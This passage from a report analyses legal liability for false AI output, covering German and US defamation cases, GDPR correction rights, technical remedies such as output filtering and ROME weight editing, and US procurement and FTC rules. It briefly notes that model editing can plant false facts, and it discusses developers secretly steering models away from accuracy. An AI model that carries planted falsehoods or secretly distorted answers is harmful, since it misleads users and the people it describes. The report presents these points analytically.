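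Other courts have leaned towards Munich's view. In September 2025, the Frankfurt regional court considered a surgeon's complaint about an AI Overview under competition law. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court accepted in principle that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false. The same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's reputation, to a claim made up by a chatbot. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno notes that this appeal may bring the question before Germany's highest civil judges.

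The most recent case involves an individual. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor and former professor whose colleague noticed a strange result in AI Mode, the part of Google's search that replies with a written answer. It attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases that all concerned another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day to explain the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action, and it kept to this after a lawyer's letter in September. The regional court in Aachen then banned the statements. Google cannot plausibly call the complaint vague, since it had a written explanation from the first day.

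### Why ChatGPT's false accusation was not libel in Georgia

The first important American case had weaker facts. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the collected evidence without a trial. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) gives three independent reasons for this result.

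The first issue was whether a reader would take the words as fact. According to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Georgia law requires that people be able to understand a libel as describing "actual facts" about the person who sues. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up. He had seen OpenAI's warnings, and the lawsuit ChatGPT was summarizing was newer than its training data. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false. The judge held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact without checking it.

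The second reason was that Walters could not show fault. An American who sues for libel generally has to prove at least negligence, which means that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it hallucinated. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Goldman, quotes the judge's answer that such a rule would make a provider liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability and not negligence. Walters also presented no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce hallucination, and Walters did not contest this.

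Goldman notes that OpenAI more or less sets the standard of its own industry, so it will probably always meet that standard. The criticism is fair, but a better-prepared claimant could now answer it by citing the AA-Omniscience results, which show that some models guess far more readily than others. The claimant could also ask why the provider did not run the question twice or check the answer against the document. Such evidence would bring the Georgia test close to the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues. But a court applying the Georgia test would judge the publisher's procedures, whereas Evans and colleagues would judge the answer itself. A careful company could therefore escape liability in Georgia for a falsehood that any competing model would have avoided.

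Walters was also a public figure, so even proving negligence would not have been enough. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public figures have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. AEI, an American think tank, reports that the judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

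The third reason concerned damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered none, and the judge also ruled out punitive damages because, according to the ABA Journal, Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

A different claimant could overcome most of these difficulties. The ruling comes from a single trial court, in a case where the reader did not believe the accusation and the victim lost nothing by it.

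### Wolf River Electric and Section 230

Wolf River Electric, a solar-energy company in Minnesota, has a much stronger complaint. People who searched for the company on Google saw AI Overviews stating that the state's attorney general had taken legal action against it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in 2025 and says customers cancelled their contracts because of what they had read.

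If the company can prove this, it has two things Walters lacked, readers who believed the falsehood and a financial loss. It is also not famous, and private claimants in most states have to prove only negligence, although Google could argue that a stricter standard applies to a business in a matter of public interest. Under a negligence standard, the central question would be what a reasonable search company does before it tells the public that the state is suing someone. The Munich court's suggestion of comparing the answer with its sources would be a natural place to start.

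A case like this also raises the question of Section 230, a 1996 provision of American law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information somebody else provided. For example, a newspaper can be liable for its own articles but not for readers' comments beneath them. The protection does not cover content that the company helped to create or develop, even in part.

A language model generates new sentences, and when it invents a lawsuit, no other person has provided the information. This argument for holding the provider responsible closely matches the Munich court's main reason. A provider can argue that a model only recombines what other people have written, much as a search engine does when it shortens a page into a snippet, but that is less convincing for inventions. An accurate paraphrase of somebody else's false article is a much harder case, because it resembles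 a snippet but the wording comes from the provider's system.

The main American rulings so far do not settle whether Section 230 protects companies when their systems invent statements. None of the Georgia court's three reasons involved Section 230, and the Delaware opinion in *Starbuck v. Google* does not discuss it. If judges extended the protection to invented statements, American victims could sue neither the company whose system made the claim nor the cited websites, which never made it. The judges in Munich were worried about the same gap.

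### Starbuck and the question of who knew

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and political activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 false statements that he says its AI products made about him between mid-August and mid-October. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and a false claim that he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Google does not argue that any of them is true.

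Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case before either side had collected evidence. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused on 24 July. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's version of events and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. This is a lower standard than in federal courts, where a claim must be plausible. The decision therefore allows Starbuck to seek documents and testimony from Google, but it does not find that Google libelled him. Google had assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI system's output can be libellous.

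One dispute was about publication, libel's requirement that someone other than the victim received the statement. The complaint names no such person for any of the 22 statements. It mentions Starbuck's children and colleagues, and two strangers who asked him about accusations they had got from Google's AI. It also relies on the chatbot's statement that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on statistics from a chatbot he accused of habitually making false statements. Adams replied that the number might be right, and that nobody yet knew enough about the system to rule it out.

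The figure is poor evidence because a language model generates a number about its own users in the same way as any other text. Unless Google gave the model access to its records, the number is meaningless. The court will not have to depend on it, because Google can search whatever logs it has kept. These could show who received each statement more reliably than witnesses usually can in a libel case.

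The other dispute was about actual malice, since both sides accepted for the moment that Starbuck is a public figure. He will eventually have to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that the particular people at Google who were responsible acted with actual malice. Showing that knowledge was spread across the company will not be enough. His most dramatic allegation again relies on the chatbot's output, which included a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before seeing evidence. The allegation has the same weakness as the user count, because a model can generate a confession to suit the question.

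Starbuck's complaints to Google are a better argument. He first posted about false statements in December 2023, when the product was called Bard. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. His lawsuit also refers to two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The earliest of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. If the letters described the same accusations and reached people who could have acted, those people may have known that the product was spreading falsehoods and let it continue. In Georgia, by contrast, nobody had warned OpenAI about Walters before Riehl asked his question.

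The court has not yet seen the letters. Their contents matter because a chatbot's answers vary. A newspaper that leaves a false article on its website after a complaint knows what it is publishing. But a chatbot may stop repeating one invented crime and generate another, and no one learns of the second from a warning about the first. In Starbuck's list, for example, a statement in August concerned eight women, and one in October concerned a conviction for assault in 2001.

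Starbuck can answer that "reckless disregard" does not require knowledge of the exact words. A company that has heard several times that its product falsely accuses one person of crimes could check answers about that person, or decline to give them. This is the more sensible way to apply the old test to a language model, because otherwise a provider would be safest if its model produced a different false statement each time. But Adams did not have to decide the point, and a higher court may see it differently.

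Google also argued that Starbuck had not properly described any damage. The judge disagreed because Starbuck had described his fear of being attacked over the false accusations, and emotional distress was enough at this stage.

### What a warning is worth

The judges in Munich and Georgia came to almost opposite conclusions about whether a provider can rely on readers' caution. Differences in the facts explain some of this. Riehl was an experienced user who had seen repeated warnings in ChatGPT. People who looked up Verlagshaus24 were using an ordinary search engine, and the text they saw contained no warning. A menu symbol beside the text opened a box with more information about the source.

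The rest of the difference is due to the legal tests. Georgia's court asked what a reasonable person who knew what the one actual reader knew would have concluded. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the court assumed that such a reader takes time to reflect. Munich's court asked how an unbiased and sensible public would understand the text, and allowed for people who read only the first lines. In Georgia, the warnings also helped OpenAI as evidence that it had been careful. Google could not have used warnings this way in Munich, because care was irrelevant to the injunction.

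Adams took neither side. The complaint did not mention Google's warnings, so the judge had no evidence of how they were worded, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Google had also cited no case on whether a warning can excuse an intentional falsehood.

If a general warning were a complete defence, every provider would display one and, as Goldman observes, there would be nothing left to litigate. The Munich approach is more persuasive for products that the public uses to look things up. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't use it to tell which one to doubt. It also doesn't protect the person accused, who never agreed to the terms of use. If Wolf River is right about its customers, people act on these answers without checking them.

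A specific warning should count for more. Google's overview could have reported that customers complain about a company with a similar name and that no source connects that company with Verlagshaus24. That would have been true and useful to anyone who had received one of the suspicious invoices, and it is close to what the later overviews did.

### What libel law can and cannot correct

All these claimants could point to a statement about them that would harm their reputations. Careless speech seldom contains such a statement. For example, a voter who is given the wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote but has not been defamed.

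Even when a false statement is about an identifiable person or company, the law covers it only if it is damaging. A false claim that somebody won a prize harms no one's reputation. The debt-collection claim in Munich came much closer to being damaging, but the publishers still lost on it.

Victims also have to find out about the false statement, which is hard because a chatbot generates its answers one at a time and in private, whereas a newspaper prints the same article for everyone. The Aachen doctor learned of the accusation only because a colleague happened to search for his name. Once victims know, they should complain in writing and keep screenshots, because notifying the company has mattered in almost every case. The Munich court didn't have to decide whether Google must act unprompted, because Google had been notified. Starbuck's best argument rests on the notice he gave, and Walters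 lost the chance of punitive damages because he gave none.

The cases moved at very different speeds. The publishers got their injunction about four months after the first overview appeared, and the doctor's case took only weeks. Walters lost after almost two years, and Starbuck took nine months to get past the first motion. An American who wins will usually receive money instead of a ban on the statement. German claimants get a ban sooner, but it covers only the statements they listed, and they have to watch for new ones.

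Liability could also make some answers worse. Some companies do run subscription traps, and people have good reason to ask about them, but a provider that fears lawsuits may instruct its model to avoid all criticism of named businesses. This would protect fraudulent businesses as well as honest ones. The Munich ruling does not require this, since a provider may still repeat a damaging fact if it can prove it, but refusing to answer is much cheaper than gathering proof.

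Individuals in Europe can also invoke data-protection law, even over an error that does not affect their reputation, such as a wrong date of birth. The Munich publishers could not use this law because it covers only natural persons.

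## Correcting a false fact about a person

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any organisation that processes information about identifiable people to keep it accurate enough for its intended use, and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct what is wrong. Article 16 adds a right to rectification, which lets people have false information about them corrected without undue delay. Article 15 lets them ask what information an organisation holds about them and where it came from. The organisation normally has a month to reply. An organisation that breaks the accuracy principle can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

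Legislators wrote these rules with files and databases in mind. If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, a clerk changes one field. The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that test whether OpenAI can make a similar correction in ChatGPT.

### A birthday and two invented murders

The first complaint concerns Max Schrems' date of birth, which ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong instead of replying that it did not have the information. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts naming Schrems only by blocking everything else about him too. OpenAI also did not disclose what data it held on him or where it came from.

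Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years. The answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In its complaint, noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and train the model further until its answers about Holmen were accurate.

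The false date for Schrems could be replaced with the true one. The murder story about Holmen has no true version, so he needs the model to stop producing it. If the model has no other information about him, the correct answer is "I don't know".

Lawyers also disagree about whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The statement about Holmen would easily appear factual, since it gave his full name, a town, a date and a prison sentence. Excluding statements because they are false would also make little sense in a law with an accuracy principle.

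### What regulators and courts have decided

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT in 2023. Its May 2024 report addressed OpenAI's best legal argument, that accuracy depends on purpose and a language model's purpose is to produce plausible text. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, the task force accepted that OpenAI does not process the data to provide accurate information. But it was concerned that users may take the output as fact anyway. Warning users therefore helps, but is "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The task force also wrote that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the rules.

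The report is less severe in practice than it sounds. It set no error rate. According to The Star's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024), the report presented its findings only as a "common denominator" among national authorities whose investigations were still open. The task force also observed that OpenAI encourages people to request erasure when rectification is too complex (Global Relay, *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*).

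Italy's data protection authority had already accepted erasure as a substitute for correction. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, partly over inaccuracy. In April it agreed to lift the ban if, among other things, OpenAI let people have false output about them corrected, or erased where correction was technically infeasible. The €15 million fine it imposed in November 2024 was for other failings, such as the lack of a legal basis for training and an unreported data breach. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's authority, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over responsibility for OpenAI nine months before the fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*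 (2026) says the fine had been the only final GDPR decision about ChatGPT's launch.

Both noyb complaints have also gone to the Irish regulator. According to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement of Schrems' complaint and then passed it on, and it reached the Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025. By June 2025 Ireland was the lead authority on Holmen's complaint. noyb objects that OpenAI's Irish office mostly employs sales staff and makes no real decisions about the model. In autumn 2026 noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* case list still showed Schrems' complaint as pending, two and a half years after it was filed, and noyb also listed Holmen's as pending. The Irish Data Protection Commission's report on its supervision of AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has sections on transparency, legal basis,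 the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification.

A Polish complaint is older than either. In 2023 the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik found errors in a biography ChatGPT had generated of him. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI first blocked requests that mentioned him, which he had not asked for, and later told him it could not correct the errors. Olejnik calls the blocking "an obvious misunderstanding". MLex's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* reported that a ruling was imminent, but as of March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum knew of no published ruling.

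The most detailed findings come from Canada, where the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones investigated OpenAI together. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never measured how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about individuals. All four regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct false information. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators also found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules, though British Columbia's finding applies only where someone used the output to make a decision about a person or passed it to another organisation. Quebec made no finding on accuracy, because its rule covers only information used to make decisions about people.

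OpenAI had retired both models by the time the findings appeared in May 2026, and the federal commissioner declared the complaints about accuracy and correction "conditionally resolved" because of newer safeguards. The evidence for those safeguards is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5-Thinking's hallucination rate on biographies was 1.0% with web browsing and 3.7% without. But OpenAI says that test covers notable figures, so it leaves out people like Holmen, about whom the web has little information.

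### Why there is no record to change

A model stores its knowledge in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly, with each adjustment depending on all the earlier ones. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the effect of any one document therefore spreads across the weights and cannot be isolated afterwards. The company also has no index of which documents changed which weights.

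An invented statement is also a problem because it may have no document behind it. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model with no information about a person's birthday will still tend to produce one. If no page gives that wrong date, deleting pages can't correct the error. Likewise, nobody has suggested that a website accused Holmen of murder.

Authorities have not agreed on whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not, and that people can therefore demand correction of a model's output but not of the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board declined to give a general answer and said regulators should assess each model separately. Correcting the output is more useful to the person concerned, because other people read it and an outsider can test whether it has changed.

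### What has to change along with a date of birth

Correcting one fact usually means changing several answers. Suppose a model says that Anna Lind, an invented politician, was born on 3 July 1985, when her actual birth date is 20 October 1987. Lind has a brother born in May 1986, and she entered parliament on 1 September 2015. Before then, the youngest person ever to enter that parliament had been 29.

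| Question | Answer from the false date | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| How old will Lind be on 1 January 2027? | 41 | 39 |
| What is Lind's star sign? | Cancer | Libra |
| Was Lind old enough, at 18, to vote on 14 September 2005? | Yes (20) | No (17) |
| Is Lind older than her brother? | Yes | No |
| How old was Lind on entering parliament? | 30 | 27 |
| Who was the youngest person to enter it? | The earlier record-holder | Lind |
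| Was Lind born on the same day as someone born on 3 July 1985? | Yes | No |

The answer to the question about the record also changes, even though the question does not mention Lind. Other answers have to stay the same, including Lind's birthplace, her brother's birthday and the birthdays of people who really were born on 3 July 1985.

A database would calculate the ages from the corrected date, but a language model may have learned "the 30-year-old newcomer" as a separate phrase and can keep producing it even after it starts giving the right date. The four available remedies can therefore be judged by whether they also correct such phrases.

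### Filtering the output

Filtering blocks the false statement before it reaches the user, without changing the model. Under the procedure OpenAI described to the Canadian regulators, the company first verifies that the information relates to the person complaining. It then checks whether ChatGPT produces the statement, and considers factors such as whether the person is a public figure. If it cannot correct the error, it adds the person's name or other details to a blocklist. One filter checks users' prompts for these details, and another checks ChatGPT's answers.

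Blocking a name works quickly and could have spared Holmen considerable harm, but it can also remove far too much. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had once falsely accused of sexual harassment. A block also removes information about everyone else with the same name. OpenAI takes no action if it cannot link the information to the person who complains, which often happens with common names. It gave the Canadian regulators no figures on how often this occurs.

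OpenAI has since developed a way to block a single detail about a public figure while allowing the rest. This answers its objection in Schrems' case that blocking the date would block everything about him. But a filter that removes "3 July 1985" from answers about Lind would still allow "Lind, 41" or "a typical Cancer". It also never supplies the right date, so it is a form of erasure rather than rectification.

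### Overriding the model with a search

A provider can also give the model better information when someone asks a question. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it now does this for some correction requests. When a later prompt concerns the person, its system nudges the model to search the web, and the model writes its answer from the pages it finds.

In Lind's case, this would work for most of the table. Given the right date, a model can work out her age or compare her with her brother. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested the general idea in 2023 on 5,000 factual changes. They found that stating the new fact in the prompt led to correct related answers more often than the weight-editing methods they tried. The system could still get the question about the youngest member wrong, because nothing in it would lead the system to look up Lind.

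Web search may fail to correct an error. If most pages give Lind's false date, a search will reinforce it. For a private person there may be no page at all, and the model may then fall back on its weights. Search seems to have worked in Holmen's case. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, which noyb attributes to web search. But a search can now find news about Holmen because of his complaint, and most victims of such errors will not be in the news.

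The provider could keep its own list of verified corrections instead of depending on the web, and add the relevant entry to the model's instructions. This would be more reliable, but the provider would hold a file of sensitive facts about people who had complained about how it handled their data. Either method also has to work wherever people can reach the model. The Canadian regulators noted that ChatGPT's search is optional and does not always run.

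### Training again

Retraining replaces the model's weights. The provider finds the documents that contain the false date, corrects or removes them, trains a new model on the cleaned text and retires the old one. This is the most thorough remedy when the error came from the training text, but no provider would retrain a large model just to correct one birth date, so in practice the person waits for the next release.

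OpenAI now uses a tool that detects and masks names, telephone numbers and other personal details before training. This should reduce the number of private facts a model can repeat, but not necessarily the number it invents, because masking hides true dates along with false ones. A new model that has never seen Lind's birthday has to abstain, and if it guesses instead, it can make the same kind of mistake as the old one.

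Fine-tuning is cheaper. The provider writes example questions with correct answers, such as several ways of asking for Lind's date of birth, and briefly trains the existing model on them. OpenAI told the regulators that it may attempt this before resorting to blocking. The extra training can also change answers about other people, so the provider has to check more than the corrected fact.

### Editing the weights

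Model editing tries to change one fact directly. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME relies on a simplified picture of one part of a model. As the model processes a person's name, a layer receives a list of numbers, k, that works roughly like a label for the person. The layer multiplies k by a table of weights, W, and the result, Wk, carries information about the person to later layers.

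To correct Lind's birthday, an engineer first finds the label k* that the model produces at the end of Lind's name. A short optimisation then finds a result v* that would make the model give the right date. Finally, the engineer changes the table so that it turns k* into v*. In its simplest form the new table is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

The part added to W is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. If the layer now receives Lind's label, the old result cancels out and v* remains. If it receives somebody else's label, k, the result moves by

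(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀk) / (k*ᵀk*)

The fraction measures how much the two labels overlap. With no overlap, the other person's facts stay the same. With an overlap of 0.1, the result for that person moves a tenth as far as Lind's did. ROME adjusts the formula with statistics from Wikipedia text so that the results for common labels move least, but the edit usually still disturbs other results somewhat.

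The formula also helps to explain the technique's two main faults. It changes what follows one label in one layer, and it contains nothing about Lind's age, her brother or the parliamentary record. Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often left related answers like these unchanged. A model that reasons in writing may do better, since it can recall the new date and calculate Lind's age from it, but only if it does not recall the old age first.

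The other fault is that small disturbances add up. Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that models edited many times with ROME or its successor MEMIT gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then abruptly broke down. Wanli Yang and colleagues, in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), found that the methods they tested failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits. They also found that single edits worked 38.5% of the time, not the 96.8% that earlier papers had suggested. Many of the earlier tests gave the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, which made the task much easier. For example, a model given "20 October" only had to complete the date, not produce all of it.

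Newer methods limit the damage. AlphaEdit, by Junfeng Fang and colleagues (2025), restricts each change to directions that have no overlap with a large sample of existing labels. Xiaojie Gu and colleagues reported the same year that their method, UltraEdit, remained accurate across a million edits. The number of edits may therefore soon stop being the main obstacle. Updating related facts is harder, because someone has to work out which answers should change before anyone can edit or check them. Finding the right place to edit is also harder than the picture of labels suggests. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the layer where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to the layer where an edit will work best.

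The measures OpenAI described to the Canadian regulators in 2026 were blocking, search and fine-tuning, not edits of this kind. Given the evidence, that is a reasonable choice for a product with many users. An attacker could also use editing, as shown by the experiment that planted false biomedical facts in a finished model.

### What a right to correction would need

The law could reasonably judge a correction by what users see and let the provider choose the method. A requirement to remove the error from the model's weights would be impossible to enforce, because nobody can inspect them for a false birthday. The right to correction would be too weak if blocking a person's name were enough, at least for someone like Schrems, who wants the true date to appear. A sensible rule would have the provider give the right answer where it can, say "I don't know" where it can't, and block the whole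 name only in an emergency.

The provider would have to accept complaints from people who have never used its product, and address the particular error instead of sending a template reply. It would also need to handle shared names. A correction could apply to the Anna Lind who sits in parliament, for instance, and the model could prompt the user to specify which Anna Lind they mean. An extract from a civil register should settle a dispute over a date of birth, but other disputes are harder, since a politician may call an accurate report of a conviction false. OpenAI currently decides who is a public figure largely by whether the person has a substantial online presence, such as a Wikipedia page, and the Canadian regulators did not have enough evidence to judge whether that process works. Somebody outside the company should be able to review such decisions. Article 18 of the GDPR already lets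 people ask an organisation to restrict its use of contested data during a dispute.

A provider should then have to prove that the correction worked. For Lind, it could ask for the date in many wordings, ask the questions in the table, and check that the answer for her brother's birthday had not changed. It should repeat the test with search on and off and through the developer interface. The Canadian regulators accept that a guarantee may be almost impossible, but a provider can still give a statistical assurance. If the false date never appears in 300 independent trials, the provider can be about 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 1% of answers to such questions. The limit should be much lower for a false accusation of murder, and 3,000 independent trials in which it never appears would reduce the limit to 0.1% with the same confidence.

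These tests cost little to run once someone has written the questions. The provider should keep them and rerun them before releasing each new model, because the new weights could bring the error back and Lind should not have to complain again.

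## Governments that require truthful output: the United States and China

A person can complain about a wrong birthday, and a business can sue over a false accusation of fraud, but a false answer about history or medicine usually names nobody who could do either. Governments can still act on such answers because they buy language models, police advertising and regulate online services. Since 2025, the United States has required truthful output from the models its government buys, and it has proposed using advertising law against companies that secretly steer their models away from accuracy. China's 2023 rules for public AI services call for accuracy and also forbid a list of content.

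### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
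- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gives three examples of past failures, and only one is clearly about accuracy. An image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The order does not name the product, but Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after users posted images like these. Another model would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. This is unequal treatment but not a false statement. The third example is a model's answer that nobody should "misgender" a person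 even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, a moral opinion that no record could disprove.

The definition of DEI is similarly mixed. It includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which any standard of accuracy would forbid. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both and disagree about how much each explains. If someone asks a model why two groups get mortgages at different rates, the truth-seeking principle requires it to describe that research, including the disagreement. A hostile official could then treat that as a breach of neutrality.

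No current model is always truthful, so the order requires the White House budget office to allow for technical limitations when it writes the detailed rules.

### What vendors have to hand over

The budget office's director, Russell Vought, issued those rules on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", which makes the wording of the neutrality principle more even-handed. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report output that breaks the principles.

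An agency judges a model mainly from documents.

| Information from the vendor | When the agency asks for it |
|---|---|
| Policy on acceptable uses | Always |
| A "card" summarising the model's training, known risks and test scores | Always |
| Guides for users | Always |
| A way to report bad output, such as a mailbox | Always |
| Training steps that affect factuality and grounding | If it wants more assurance |
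| Hidden instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete, conflicting or open to interpretation | If it wants more assurance |
| Results of tests for bias, honesty and accuracy | If it wants more assurance |
| Features that make the model cite its sources | If it wants more assurance |
| Changes made to comply with state or foreign rules | If it wants more assurance |

The memo specifies no pass mark, test questions or reference work for checking answers. A card that reports a high hallucination rate satisfies the request as well as one that reports a low rate. Agencies may use the documents to compare bids, so an agency that cared about accuracy could set its own threshold, but the memo does not require it to.

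Suppose a federal health agency buys a model, and an employee reports that it gave Iowa's Medicaid limit when asked for Oklahoma's. The agency can look up the right figure and ask the vendor to fix the error. Under the memo, the agency should be able to terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to take corrective action. It is less clear what happens if the vendor tries and only partly succeeds. The executive order refers to noncompliance that continues after a reasonable period to fix it, and in that case the vendor also pays the cost of removing the model. An agency will therefore find it easier to punish a vendor for not cooperating than for being inaccurate.

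The vendor can challenge a termination before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims, as with other federal contracts. The public has no similar recourse, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Someone who gets the wrong limit from the agency's chatbot can only report the error.

The rule does not bind national security systems, though the memo encourages agencies to apply it there, and it does not cover models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence. It lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, circulated a draft clause, 552.239-7001, that would add the principles to its standard terms. The draft does not bind vendors, but the memo requires agencies to add contract terms whether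 or not the clause is adopted.

Despite these gaps, the memo is useful because an agency can ask for a model's hidden instructions and learn how the developer has told the model to handle disputed questions. Users of the public product often cannot find this out. The government is also only choosing what to buy, so a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else.

### From buying models to policing them

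Executive Order 14319 advised the government to hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. Less than five months later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider regulating them. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Trump wanted the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that make companies alter the truthful output of AI models.

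The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026 and asked for comments by the end of the month. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the statement came almost four months after the order's deadline. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the statement's reasoning in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

Suppose a company sells a homework assistant that it has secretly trained to exaggerate one country's part in winning a war. The commission would first look at what the company promised. It believes AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows. Even if the advertisements never mention history, a parent would reasonably expect the assistant to aim for the right answer.

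The hidden training breaks that promise, because the assistant pursues a goal the user did not request and would not expect. To win a case, the FTC would have to show that the company's conduct was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that could affect what the consumer does. A parent who knew about the training might well have bought something else. The commission gives a similar example, in which a developer trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices".

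The company could avoid liability by telling customers what it had done, but a line in the terms of service would probably not be enough. Neither would a one-time notice, if later advertising leaves customers with the impression that the assistant gives the best answer it can. In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), the law firm Steptoe suggests that companies check their public claims against what their models are designed to optimise.

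If the assistant merely gets the date of a battle wrong, the commission sees no deception. It treats hallucinations as a result of limited technology and resources, and objects only if a company misrepresents how often they happen. According to Spencer Fane, another law firm, the commission also accepts that a system may balance accuracy against brevity or clarity, and that users may ask for fiction.

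Finally, the FTC warns that steering may be deceptive even if a company does it to comply with a state's rules, in a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC adds that Section 5 may override conflicting state laws, and its main example is Colorado's law on AI and discrimination.

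### Claims about a model and claims by a model

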